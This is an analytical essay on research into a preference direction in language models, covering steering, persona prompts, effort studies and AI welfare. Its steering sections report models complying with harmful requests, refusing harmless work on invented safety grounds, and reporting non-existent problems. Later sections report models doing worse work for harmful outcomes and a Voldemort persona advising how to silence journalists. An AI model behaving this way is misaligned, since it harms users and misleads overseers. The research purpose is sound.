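Gilg and colleagues made this comparison with the Damien Kross prompt. They took 500 harmful requests from BailBench and had a language model rewrite each as a benign request on the same topic. In a blind check of 15 pairs, a human reader agreed with 29 of the 30 labels. They then added a reply that fulfilled each request and computed the probe's score at the token that closes the reply. The table gives the average score of the harmful versions minus that of the benign versions on Gemma. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the change as a share of the original gap.

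| Probe trained on | Default Assistant | Damien Kross | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 | 125% |
| Text encoder's output | −3.23 | −1.01 | 69% |

Under the persona prompt, the probe on Gemma's activations scored the harmful version higher, while the encoder still scored the benign version higher. Gilg and colleagues conclude that descriptive features are not enough to produce the reversal. They also checked that the encoder's scores could reverse. On true and false statements, a prompt that told the model to lie reversed both the encoder's scores and the probe's. The Aura persona, which is unusual but not cruel, narrowed the gap on harmful requests without reversing it, so a strong persona prompt does not by itself reverse the scores.

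The comparison is less clear-cut than the change of sign suggests, because the encoder's gap also shrank by more than two-thirds. What the encoder picked up from the words of the conversation therefore accounts for much of the movement. The evidence for an evaluative representation is how much further Gemma's gap moved.

The clean reversal also appeared only on Gemma and only after the reply. At the end of the user's message on both models, and after the reply on Qwen, the gap narrowed but the benign requests stayed ahead. The encoder even separated harmful from benign requests better than the probe did at the end of the user's message. This position matters most for how the model represents a task, because the model has processed the request but not a reply. After the reply, the activations also reflect a text in which somebody has carried out the request. So before the reply, the Damien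 Kross prompt changes how the model represents a harmful request but doesn't make the probe favour harm, even though the character's choices favour it.

Gilg and colleagues also tested the preference vector on material other than tasks. They used the probe they had trained on tasks to score about 500 true and 500 false statements that both models could reliably tell apart. True statements scored higher on average, by about 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma and 1.27 on Qwen. When a prompt told Gemma that it was a compulsive liar, the difference at the end of the user's message became −1.84. On political statements, switching between a Democratic and a Republican persona prompt reversed the sign of the difference on Qwen. On Gemma, the difference was large with the Democratic prompt and almost zero with the Republican one.

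These results fit a representation of "good" that covers more than tasks. They are weaker evidence that the representation belongs to the model's own valuation, because the encoder separated the statements about as well without a persona prompt.

### Does one probe work for several characters?

Gilg and colleagues tested whether a probe trained on the default Assistant also works for other characters. They gave Gemma each of the six long persona prompts, applied the probe to the resulting activations, and compared its predictions with that character's own utilities. If each character had its own way of representing preferences, the probe should be useless for the others, except where their preferences happened to match the Assistant's. As a baseline, they used the correlation between the character's utilities and the Assistant's, which is the result a probe would get if it always predicted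 the Assistant's preferences.

The probe beat the baseline for all six characters. For Damien Kross, the baseline was −0.146 and the probe reached 0.243. The researchers then trained a probe on each of the seven characters, including the Assistant, and tested it on the other six. All 42 combinations beat their baselines, with an average correlation of about 0.44.

The probe only has to respond somewhat to the persona to beat the baseline. Its correlation of 0.243 with Damien Kross's utilities accounts for about 6% of their variation. In the earlier write-up, the default probe's predictions had a correlation of −0.16 with the same character's utilities. That experiment used a different set of tasks, a neighbouring layer and a different token at the boundary between the user's message and the reply. If these differences can change the sign of the correlation, there is little reason to be confident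 in the exact figure for this character.

The probes also remained biased towards their training characters. In the 30 combinations that did not involve the Assistant, the predictions correlated at 0.43 with the utilities of the character under test and at 0.674 with those of the training character. A probe trained on the mathematician and applied to the slacker would typically produce a ranking closer to the mathematician's. With the number of tasks held at 2,000, increasing the number of training characters from one to four raised the average correlation on characters outside the training set from 0.49 to 0.71.

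The probe weights look quite different from one character to another. The average cosine similarity between the seven probes, which would be 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was only 0.09. Gilg and colleagues argue that this doesn't show that the characters use different representations. If two activations always rise and fall together, a probe that puts all its weight on one will make the same predictions as a probe that puts all its weight on the other, although their weights are perpendicular. The success of the transfer is better evidence than the angle between the weights, but that success is only partial.

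An early abstract of the paper described the preference representation as "largely shared across personas". The conclusion of the latest version says only that personas share some of the machinery and that the evidence is not yet conclusive. The weaker wording fits the results better, because something in the activations tracks the preferences of more than one persona, but a substantial part of what each probe learns is specific to the persona it was trained on.

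### Pushing the model along the preference vector

So far the evidence is correlational, and a representation could track preferences without influencing them. Gilg and colleagues therefore steered Gemma while it chose between two tasks without a persona prompt. At one layer, they changed the activations of every token in the two task descriptions:

$$x_t \leftarrow x_t + cN\hat{w} \quad \text{(task A)}, \qquad x_t \leftarrow x_t - cN\hat{w} \quad \text{(task B)}.$$

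Here $\hat{w}$ is the preference vector scaled to length 1, $N$ is the average length of the activations at that layer, and $c$ sets the steering strength. At layer 23, the model picked task A about 1% of the time when $c$ was −0.06 and about 99% of the time when it was 0.06. The effect was similar when one task was harmful and the other benign. Steering in a random direction with the same strength had no effect.

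The researchers call the range of strengths exploratory because they extended it to 0.06 after seeing the results on the 150 test pairs. They had also chosen layer 23 using 50 pairs from the same pool, and 38 of the test pairs shared at least one task with those 50. Such choices can inflate a small effect, but they could hardly create one that covers almost the whole range.

Steering only one of the two tasks produced about half the swing. When both tasks were benign, pushing one down nearly always made the model pick the other, while pushing one up made the model only slightly more likely to pick it. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the model already values most benign tasks highly, which leaves little room for an increase.

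*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* had found a much weaker effect. Steering changed the choice rate by about 17 percentage points, and the causal evidence was described in the write-up as weak. The steering was half as strong, at 3% of the average length, and the preference vector came from a different layer, layer 31. The model's choice was divided on the 300 pairs used, which should have made them easier to influence. But the selection pooled both orders of the tasks, so it also admitted pairs in which the model always picked the first task. The two figures may also measure different things, since the 17 points seem to be the shift from the unsteered rate, whereas 1% to 99% is the distance between the two extremes.

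The choice of layer is probably the main reason. When Gilg and colleagues repeated the steering at 20 layers, the effect rose sharply from layer 17, peaked at layer 23 and collapsed above layer 35. Steering therefore worked best at an earlier layer than prediction, which worked best at layer 32.

Another experiment suggests why late steering is less effective. The researchers ran a pair of tasks in one order, copied the activations at the token that closes the user's message, and pasted them into a run with the same tasks in the opposite order. Pasting at any single layer up to layer 24 almost never changed the choice. Pasting at a layer between 28 and 34 changed more than half of the choices, and at layer 35 the effect nearly vanished. The model seems to have stored its choice at the closing token by about layer 28, so changing the task descriptions in later layers has less effect.

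In one set of prompts, pasting activations at the closing token across all layers changed 84% of choices. It still changed 31% when Gilg and colleagues replaced both tasks with unrelated ones, which suggests that the token partly carries a signal to pick whichever task is in a given position. When they kept the original tasks but changed the labels from A and B to 1 and 2, it changed 75%. They attribute the difference between 84% and 31% to a signal about the preferred task itself, but call the evidence tentative. Because pasting replaces all the activations at the token, it helps locate the choice in the model but doesn't show that the preference vector carries it.

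Steering also changed how the model responded to requests. When Gilg and colleagues added the preference vector to all tokens with $c$ at 0.05, the default Assistant complied with 65% of harmful requests, up from none. With $c$ at −0.05, it refused some benign requests, citing invented safety concerns. In another test, they applied negative steering only to the part of a long business prompt that might contain an ethical problem. The model then reported non-existent problems in 49% of harmless prompts, compared with 2% when they steered a neutral passage of similar length instead.

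Steering also changed the model's ratings of tasks, but at a different point in the text. In the earlier write-up, adding the vector to the task description had no noticeable effect on the ratings, while adding it at the start of the reply or throughout the reply moved them from mostly "bad" to between "neutral" and "good" in two of the three response formats.

A reader of the earlier write-up suggested that the probe instead detects what the next passage is likely to focus on. On this view, a model that picks a task is only continuing a text, and steering makes one part of the prompt a more likely subject for the continuation. Gilg replied that the probe works on the activations of a single task, outside any choice. This is a good answer for the probe's training, since every task there would be the focus of the reply. It is less complete for steering, where two tasks compete and steering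 could draw the model towards one without making the model value it more. The invented safety concerns are harder to explain with the reader's interpretation, because they involve a change of attitude towards a single request.

### How much of the causal claim is left?

The steering result has not carried over to Qwen-3.5-122B. The probe predicted utilities better on Qwen than on Gemma, but the largest swing at the usual steering strength was 0.06, compared with 0.94 on Gemma. Much stronger steering at layer 38 raised the swing to at most 0.17. Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. Gilg and colleagues note that steering with a single direction tends to have less effect on such models.

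The failure may also have a simpler cause, which is that the researchers steered Qwen at the wrong layers. On Gemma, steering worked best between layers 17 and 26, which are 27% to 42% of the way through the model. The six layers tried on Qwen were at 25%, 50% and later, so none fell within that range. Layer 38, where the researchers tried stronger pushes, is 79% of the way through, and steering Gemma that late doesn't work either. Relative depth is only a rough guide to what a layer does, and the pilot had just ten pairs of tasks. It shows that a direction can predict choices accurately without controlling them, but it leaves open whether Qwen's choices depend on a similar direction at a layer nobody has steered yet.

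A more serious problem for the causal claim comes from removing the preference vector in Gemma itself. At each token, Gilg and colleagues subtracted the part of the activations that lies along it:

$$x \leftarrow x - (x \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}.$$

Removing this direction left 98% to 99% of the model's choices unchanged, even at layer 23, where steering is most effective. If the model needed the direction to choose, removing it should have made its choices erratic or moved them towards an even split. Removing a random direction left only 75% to 97% of choices unchanged.

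The most likely explanation is that the model can reach the same choice in other ways. Gilg and colleagues removed the preference vector and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe predicted utilities for familiar topics almost as well as the original. It failed on unseen topics, which suggests that it relied on features of particular topics. But it tracked the preferences of various characters nearly as well as the original did, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58, so induced preferences are represented along at least two directions.

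The researchers also mention that removing one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a change to matter. The control makes this less plausible, because removing a single random direction sometimes changed a quarter of the choices. It is unclear why a random direction would matter more than the preference vector. Removing several directions together would be more informative.

Steering therefore shows that pushing along the preference vector is enough to change Gemma's choices. It does not show that the vector is necessary, or that ordinary differences along it normally decide between two tasks. The pushes may be larger than anything that occurs naturally. If the activations were spread evenly over all 5,376 dimensions, their typical component along any one direction would be $1/\sqrt{5376}$, or about 1.4%, of their length. A push of 6% is more than four times that. Real activations are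 far from evenly spread, so this comparison is rough, but it is a reason for caution in using strong pushes to infer how Gemma normally chooses.

For an induced preference, the claim is that the instruction changes the task's position along the preference vector and that this change alters the choice. Tests with persona prompts support the first part and steering the default Assistant supports the second, but neither tests whether the change produced by the instruction alters the choice. A direct test would give the model the prompt "You hate cheese" and then, at the tokens of the cheese task, reset only the component along the preference vector to its value without the prompt. If the model went back to picking cheese tasks at its default rate, the instruction would be working through this representation. If it still avoided them, the change in the probe's score would be a sign of the induced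 dislike but not its cause.

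## Is the model preferring something, or only following an instruction?

Gemma-3-27B receives the prompt "You adore cheese" as part of the user's message, and post-training rewards chat models for doing what users want. The model may therefore pick a cheese task because it infers that the user expects it to, just as it would after "Choose the task about cheese". If so, the model is only following an instruction, and calling its choice a preference doesn't help explain it.

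Consistent behaviour doesn't show that the model has a preference. A model that was only following an instruction to favour cheese would also do so when the wording changed, rate cheese tasks highly, propose cheese for the week's blog posts and still do so twenty turns later. It could also favour cheese less strongly when told "You quite like cheese" than when told "You adore cheese".

The activations also leave the question open. The probe's score for cheese tasks changes with the prompt, as it should if it measures preference. But the preference vector might instead control how strictly the model follows its persona prompt (the obedience reading). Or it might represent how well a task matches what the prompt calls for (the fit reading), or how strongly the context draws attention to a task (the salience reading).

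Gilg and colleagues give six replies in an appendix, mainly to the view that the model is only following an instruction. They say their evidence weighs against this view but does not rule out every explanation based on instruction-following or salience.

### Steering characters against their prompts

The steering experiments address this question most directly. While Gemma played each of the six characters, the researchers pushed one task up along the preference vector and the other down, as they had with the default Assistant. They always used the vector from the Assistant's probe. Averaged over the characters, Gemma picked a task about 5% of the time when they pushed that task down hardest and about 95% when they pushed it up hardest. The difference was at least 81 percentage points for every character.

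The most informative pairs offered the model, prompted as Damien Kross, one harmful and one benign task. His prompt calls for the harmful task, but the model nearly always picked the benign one when the researchers used the vector to push it up. If the vector controlled obedience, this push would have made the model follow the prompt more closely and choose the harmful task. Choosing the benign task is what we would expect if the vector controlled preference, so the result is good evidence against the obedience reading.

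The fit reading is still possible, however. If the vector marks a task as what the prompt calls for, adding it to a benign task marks that task falsely, and the model picks it for that reason. Steering one task at a time doesn't distinguish the two accounts. When both tasks were benign, steering toward one hardly changed the default Assistant's choice, but under the Damien Kross prompt it raised the rate at which the model chose that task above 70%. This could equally be because Damien Kross places little value on benign tasks, which leaves room for an increase, or because benign tasks are a poor match for his prompt.

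The default Assistant is harder for the fit reading to explain, because the same vector controls its choices even though there is no persona prompt for a task to match. Tasks could instead match the role that post-training gave the model, but a harmful request fails to match that role mostly in the sense that the Assistant avoids such requests. If "fit" means agreement with what the current character would choose, it is hard to distinguish from that character's preference.

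Another result in the same study fits fairly well with the view that the model is only following an instruction. Gilg and colleagues asked Gemma open-ended questions under the Damien Kross prompt and steered it as it answered. On questions about the character himself, where there was nothing harmful to refuse, positive steering raised a blind judge's average rating of evilness from 3.14 to 4.9. Steering the other way brought back the Assistant's voice. Positive steering also raised the character's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 95%, and it made the default Assistant comply with 45%. In one unsteered reply, the model had declined to play the character, so steering apparently made it follow the persona prompt more fully.

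The researchers describe this as amplifying the active persona. A vector that represented how much the current character values something could have this effect, but so could one that controlled obedience. The choices between harmful and benign tasks are better evidence because the two explanations predict different choices there.

### How much do the other replies add?

Steering still worked when the researchers moved the Damien Kross prompt to an earlier message. When they steered both tasks, the choice rate ranged from 0.099 to 0.901, compared with 0.059 to 0.941 before the move. When they steered one task, it ranged from 0.314 to 0.676, compared with 0.257 to 0.719. This is very weak evidence that the model is doing more than following an instruction, because chat models routinely follow instructions from earlier in a conversation. Steering also works with no persona prompt at all, so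 moving the prompt was unlikely to stop it.

The more interesting reply uses conflicting prompts. "You love math; you find cheese tedious" gives no instruction for a math problem about cheese. The model has to weigh one attitude against the other, and the probe's score tracks the resulting choices. Gilg and colleagues conclude that the probe detects how the model itself resolves the conflict.

This is evidence, but the correlation of 0.88 that *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reports covers tasks that match either half of the prompt, including those with no conflict to resolve, such as a story about cheese. A separate figure for tasks that match both halves would be more convincing. Even that would not rule out instruction-following, because an employee given two conflicting orders can decide which matters more without liking either job.

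Gilg and colleagues trained the probe without persona prompts, so nothing in the training favoured a direction that detects agreement with one. They concede that this only makes it plausible that the probe isn't detecting such agreement, because a signal for compliance might happen to line up with what the Assistant prefers. Such an overlap is likely, since every training task is a user's request, and the ones the Assistant ranks lowest are harmful requests that it tends to refuse. A probe that detected only whether the model was about to comply would therefore have predicted part of the ranking.

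Steering the default Assistant offers some evidence that the vector is not a general compliance signal. When the researchers steered in one direction, the Assistant refused harmless requests on invented safety grounds and rated its willingness 0 on a scale from 1 to 10. When they steered in the other direction, it rated its willingness 12 but also refused work as beneath it, which a pure compliance signal should not cause. However, these are illustrative examples, and a rating of 12 out of 10 suggests that steering had taken the model outside its normal range. The remaining evidence against mere instruction-following is that the Assistant's probe also works for characters trained into the weights of a smaller model, where there is no persona prompt to obey.

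All six replies concern what the preference vector encodes, and none directly tests why an unsteered model picks cheese tasks after the prompt "You adore cheese". Testing that requires evidence about what else the prompt changes.

### What should a preference do besides settle a choice?

People weigh their likes and dislikes against other considerations. Someone who dislikes cheese may still accept a cheese task if the alternative is bad enough, whereas an order to avoid cheese applies whatever the alternative. We can test for this distinction in a model. Suppose that a math problem about cheese has 2 more units of utility than a dull formatting task by default, and that "You hate cheese" lowers the utility of cheese tasks by 1.5 units when the alternatives are neutral. If the model weighs the dislike against other considerations, the math problem still has an advantage of 0.5 units, and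 the model should pick it in 69% of trials. If the prompt works as a ban, the model should almost never pick it. Gemma continued to favour mathematics under the conflicting prompts, which suggests weighing, but measuring how much extra utility it takes to offset the dislike would be a more direct test.

A liking also persists when someone is free to ignore it. If a manager tells an employee to take the cheese account and later says that any account will do, the employee no longer has to follow the order but still has the same tastes. An experimenter could add "You are free to choose whichever task you want" to each of two prompts, "You adore cheese" and "Choose tasks about cheese". If the model returned to its default choices only with the second prompt, it would be treating the two prompts differently.

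People also act on their preferences without being asked about them, and they often work harder for outcomes they want. Two recent studies tested whether models without persona prompts do the same. We can use their results to judge how much to expect of an induced preference.

### Do models work harder for outcomes they prefer?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first fitted each model's utilities for political policies and for saving different numbers of people of a given religion or nationality, or animals of a given species. These utilities predicted about 94% of new choices.

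The models then wrote essays, grant-proposal abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese as competition entries. They were told in the prompt that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. This outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. A panel of three language models compared 8,400 pairs of entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

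The researchers used similar comparisons to test whether anything else in the prompt could change the quality of the work. The table gives the percentage of comparisons, excluding ties, that the first-named condition won, so 50 means no difference.

| Comparison | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 50.2 | 53.8 | 52.7 | 47.9 | 51.2 |
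| Exhortation or no exhortation | 84.0 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 61.8 | 76.8 |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 74.4 | 60.8 | 55.1 | 54.4 | 61.2 |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.8 | 29.9 | 46.9 | 44.4 | 40.5 |

Preferred outcomes did not reliably improve any model's work on any task. The exhortation reliably improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. It also changed measurable features of the text. For example, it made incident reports about 66 words longer, while a preferred outcome added fewer than two words.

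The 95% confidence interval for the effect of preferred outcomes runs from 48.7% to 53.6%. If we convert these win rates into differences in quality using the inverse of $\Phi$, the upper limit is 0.09, compared with 0.73 for telling the model to try hard. Any average benefit from a preferred outcome is therefore probably no more than about an eighth as large.

Zhou and Ackerman also checked for simpler explanations. The exhortation improved the essays, so the models had room to do better, but offering a preferred outcome worked no better than the standard prompt without an exhortation (48.6%). A larger utility gap between the two outcomes did not produce a larger difference in quality, and letting the models reason before writing did not help either. The researchers conclude that a coherent ranking of outcomes is not evidence that those outcomes motivate a model.

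The result for harmful outcomes complicates that conclusion. Even after the researchers filtered out refusals, models wrote worse when success would fund something harmful. The models presumably prefer to avoid such outcomes, so one kind of aversion seems to affect their work. The drop in quality may be a partial refusal learned in post-training, because the researchers chose outcomes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose. In the main comparison, many of the low-ranked outcomes were still benefits, such as saving the lives of animals that the model ranked low, so it tests preferences between benefits more than strong aversions.

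In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute found that preferences carried over to some behaviour but not reliably to performance. They tested five unnamed frontier models on 72 entities a user might donate to. In separate queries, they asked each model which entities it preferred and where the user should give money. When the models chose between pairs of entities, the correlations between the two rankings were 0.94 to 0.98. When the models divided $100,000 among 36 entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. All five models also refused to give advice more often about entities they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

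No prompt told the models to act on their preferences, so these effects were more than answers to a question about what they preferred. Still, recommending an entity is similar to saying which one is better. The prompt for pairs also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences.

Slama and colleagues tested performance on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and told the model that a correct answer would help the user win money for a particular entity. In two models, accuracy rose with the model's preference for the entity, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64. Two others showed no significant relationship. In the fifth, the correlation was negative, at −0.24 on the larger set of questions, but it met the preregistered significance threshold only on the smaller set. Even the strongest effect was tiny, with accuracy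 rising from 88.9% to 89.5%, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427.

The study found no significant effect on two sets of longer tasks: GAIA, which requires tools such as web search, and Cybench, a set of computer-security challenges. But these tests could easily have missed an effect of that size. Each model made 1,325 attempts at GAIA tasks and 400 at Cybench tasks for its five most preferred entities, and the same numbers for its five least preferred. If the attempts were independent and succeeded about half the time, the study could reliably detect only differences of about five percentage points or more on GAIA and ten or more on Cybench.

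Slama and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness may suppress the influence of preferences, or that the preferences may be shallow associations with little effect on behaviour. They also stress that their evidence is correlational. An entity that a model ranks low might differ from the others in some way that makes the questions harder to answer. They propose manipulating the context to study causation. A persona prompt is one way to do this, because it can change the model's attitude towards an entity while keeping the entity the same.

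Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, came closer to this by adding motivating or demotivating sentences before tasks. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Warning models that effort would be futile made them avoid a task when they had a choice. When they had no choice, the warning reduced the effort and quality that judges saw in their work. Promising a $1,000 reward made models choose a task more often, but motivating sentences had mixed effects on performance.

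The warning told the model that there was "no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction to do poor work, so the experiment doesn't separate motivation from obedience. It suggests that a prompt can lower the quality of work more easily than raise it, so "You hate cheese" might have a larger effect than "You adore cheese". Models also performed better on tasks for which they reported more motivation, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.41. Differences in difficulty may explain part of this, since the tasks that received low ratings included counting to a billion.

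### An effort test for induced preferences

Comparing essays about cheese written after "You adore cheese" and "You hate cheese" wouldn't show which character worked harder. The two would say different things about cheese even if they made the same effort, and the judges could guess which was which. Zhou and Ackerman's competition avoids this problem because the promised outcome need not appear in the work.

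An experimenter could give the model one of the two persona prompts and ask for a report on a server failure. In one version, a winning report would fund a cheese museum, and in the other a stamp museum. Incident reports are a good choice because the exhortation improved them in all seven models, whereas it improved translations in only four. Blind judges would compare the two reports written under the same persona prompt. If $w$ is the share of comparisons that the cheese-museum version wins, the effect is

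$$D = w_{\text{adore}} - w_{\text{hate}}.$$

A cheese museum might be a more attractive prize whatever the persona, but this would tend to raise both win rates and largely cancel out in $D$. If "You hate cheese" made the model write badly in general, both reports in a pair would suffer. A positive $D$ therefore means the attitude in the prompt changed how well the model worked for cheese. If the true win rates were 55% and 45%, about 400 comparisons under each prompt would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

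To test whether the model is only following an instruction, the experimenter also needs a prompt such as "Whenever you choose between tasks, choose the one about cheese". This prompt should affect choices as much as "You adore cheese" does, but it doesn't mention effort or museums. If only "You adore cheese" improved the model's reports for the cheese museum, obedience to an order about choices could not explain the improvement.

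If the test found no effect, the induced preference could still be real, since the models' default preferences had no detectable effect in the same kind of test. A positive result wouldn't show that the model really wanted the museum, because an actor playing a cheese lover would also work harder for the museum, and the comparison of "world-class" with "skilled" writers shows that assigning a role can affect quality. Effort can help distinguish a liking from an order, but not from a thorough performance of a liking, and whether those two differ in some other way depends on what a desire is.

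### Desire, role-play and the persona

Philosophers often use "desire" for any mental state that motivates, as PhilPapers' *desire and motivation* explains. A belief is accurate if it matches the world, while a desire has the function of making the world match it. Evaluation theories hold, more specifically, that to desire something is to evaluate it as good, according to *A puzzle for evaluation theories of desire* (Grzankowski, 2021). The evaluation is a belief or judgement in one version of the theory and more like a perception in another.

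*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* cites Butlin's chapter *Desire in AI* for the view that desires are evaluative representations that drive behaviour, perhaps with further functional properties. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, the chapter considers arguments for and against attributing desires to AI systems.

The best argument for applying this view to induced preferences is that it defines a desire by what it does, not by where it came from. A person who acquires a taste from an advertisement still has that taste. Similarly, if "You adore cheese" changes how the model evaluates a task, and this evaluation produces the choice, the model has something that meets the basic definition of a desire, even though a prompt caused it. But existing experiments have not shown that the change produced by the prompt is what alters the choice, and the weak effects on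 performance cast doubt on how much behaviour such evaluations drive.

Another of Butlin's papers, *Directive Content*, identifies a problem that also lies behind the obedience objection. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, we do not know what makes a representation instruct a system to perform an action rather than describe the action as having a certain value. "Pick the cheese task" and "the cheese task is good" lead to the same result when the model can only choose between two tasks. They could lead to different results when choosing the cheese task has a downside, or when the model has to work towards an outcome.

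Shanahan and colleagues would explain the same behaviour as role-play, with no desire in the model itself. This account can explain the activations as well as the choices. To portray a cheese lover convincingly, a model must represent what the character values, but it doesn't have to share those values, just as a novelist can keep track of what a villain wants without wanting it too. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* itself suggests that pre-training may produce representations of what the model's current role values. The account also explains why the desire is so easy to reverse, since an author can change a character's tastes in one sentence.

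The comparison with a novelist is imperfect because novelists have desires of their own, and their characters' desires don't determine what they choose in their own lives. In Gemma, the same vector controls the choices of the default Assistant and of all six characters, and there is no clear evidence of a separate author with its own preferences. If there is no such author, it is less obvious in what sense the characters' preferences are pretended. A defender of the role-play account can accept this and conclude that the default Assistant's preferences are no more real than Damien Kross's.

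The desires may also be real but belong to the persona. The best evidence is that what the model favours depends on the character it is playing. The same steering made Damien Kross more evil and the contrarian more contrarian, but left the Assistant's evilness at the bottom of the scale. If the Assistant were only obeying a request to act like someone else, we might expect its own preferences to show through.

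Gilg and colleagues looked for such a pattern in the errors of their probes. They removed the part of each probe's predictions that matched the preferences of the character it was trained on or the one it was tested on, then compared the remainder with the other characters' preferences. The remainder most resembled the mathematician's preferences. The Assistant came second but did not stand out, since it was barely distinguishable from Aura and the strategist. This evidence is indirect, because a probe's errors may not reveal everything beneath a persona.

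Beckmann and Butlin also give an argument for locating the mind in the virtual instance. A model's attention mechanism carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and they argue that this sustains connections over time that resemble psychological ones. On that view, a new persona prompt halfway through a conversation could change the desires of a single continuing mind.

The persona view helps least with short prompts such as "You adore cheese", which don't replace the Assistant with another persona. It remains unclear whether the Assistant has come to like cheese or is following an instruction to act as if it does.

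### What would follow for AI welfare?

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* distinguishes whether a system matters morally from what would be good for it if it does. Suppose a developer writes "You love tedious formatting tasks" before giving a model a long formatting job. If the model can have welfare, and a desire is only an evaluation that drives behaviour, the sentence might create a desire and the job might satisfy it. A developer could then improve a model's life by adding one sentence to a prompt, or make it worse by writing "You hate formatting" before the same job.

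*AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* explains that many theorists who base welfare on desires count only "genuine" ones, because satisfying certain compulsions doesn't seem to make a person's life better. A love of formatting that lasts only as long as the prompt might not qualify either, depending on what makes a desire genuine. If genuine desires require a connection to conscious experience, no prompt could give one to a system without consciousness.

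On the role-play account, the developer has changed what the model will write but has not helped or harmed anyone. A complaint about formatting would also be part of the performance, so it would be little evidence of harm. On the persona view, a prompt long enough to replace the Assistant with a character who enjoys formatting would not benefit the Assistant, because the enjoyment would belong to a different character.

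Whether the model consciously feels anything is a separate question. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin starts from the idea that pleasant and unpleasant experiences represent things as good or bad, and asks what features a state needs to do this. Evidence that the preference vector is evaluative would bear on that question, but it would not show that the model is conscious. Zhou and Ackerman suggest that models may also lack the feelings that would accompany motivation in people, because the preferences they measured don't motivate the models. This is weak evidence, since a person can care deeply about an outcome and still work no harder for it.

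## Do instructed preferences resemble preferences formed in training?

Developers can give a model a preference for tasks about cheese by adding a sentence to its prompt or by training it. The two preferences could resemble each other in the choices they lead to, in how well they persist when a user tries to undo them, and in how the model represents them internally. They could also be similar in one respect but not another. For example, a prompted model and a trained one might pick the same tasks until a user asks for neutral behaviour, after which only the trained model keeps picking tasks about cheese.

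The more instructed preferences resemble trained ones inside the model, the more researchers can rely on persona prompts to test probes meant for trained preferences. Marks and colleagues' account gives some reason to expect that the two share a representation, but prompting a model towards a character and training it towards the same character could still produce different internal representations.

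### How an instruction becomes a trained preference

Trained preferences sometimes begin as instructions. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B) to take on each of eleven characters. These include a sarcastic assistant, a loving one and a saboteur that hides malice in advice that looks helpful. For each character, they wrote about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease".

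A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, received these statements in a system prompt and answered users' questions in character. The small model answered the same questions without a persona prompt. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation, a training method that makes one answer more likely relative to another. In its basic form, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

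Here $x$ is the user's question, $y_c$ is the larger model's answer in character, and $y_r$ is the small model's ordinary answer. $\pi$ is the probability that the small model gives an answer during training, and $\pi_0$ is that probability before training. $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ (0.1 in this study) controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the original. Since $x$ does not include the statements about the character, the small model learns to answer without a persona prompt in the way the larger model answered with one.

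In a second stage, the small model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers also trained it on these texts. They hoped the model would fill in details of the character that the original statements left out.

To find out which traits the models favoured, Maiya and colleagues told each model to adopt one of two traits, such as pedantic or supportive, without revealing its choice. Another model judged from the reply which trait the first had picked. The researchers used 25,000 such replies to give about 150 traits Elo scores, the kind of rating used in chess. The scores work much like utilities. If one trait leads another by 400 points, the model should pick it about ten times as often.

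The three models' rankings of the traits had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving character. The scores also became much more spread out, so the models' preferences were stronger as well as more similar. Training lowered the scores of opposing traits too, although the statements described only the behaviour the researchers wanted. A persona prompt might have the same effects, but Maiya and colleagues did not test prompted models this way.

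### The same character by prompt and by training

*Personascope* (June 2026) compares the two routes more directly. Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the persona of Lord Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, by putting 32 biographical examples in the prompt, by using a two-sentence system prompt, or by fine-tuning the model (training it further on a small set of examples). They also fine-tuned a gated version to adopt the persona only when the prompt contained certain tags.

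A judge, also GPT-4.1, scored each version on two scales from 0 to 1. Adoption depth measures whether the model claims to be the character, denies being an AI and maintains these claims under pressure. Value drift measures how far its behaviour moves towards harm, for example by counting how many harmful requests it stops refusing. The table also includes a shorter prompt, "You are Lord Voldemort."

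| How GPT-4.1 became Voldemort | Adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Gated fine-tuning, with the tags present | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt with the name only | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| Full system prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |

All the versions introduced themselves as Voldemort, but they differed in what they would do. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version with examples in its prompt refused. The plain fine-tuned version suggested finding something compromising in their past, and the version with the full system prompt praised the question and recommended turning the public against the journalists.

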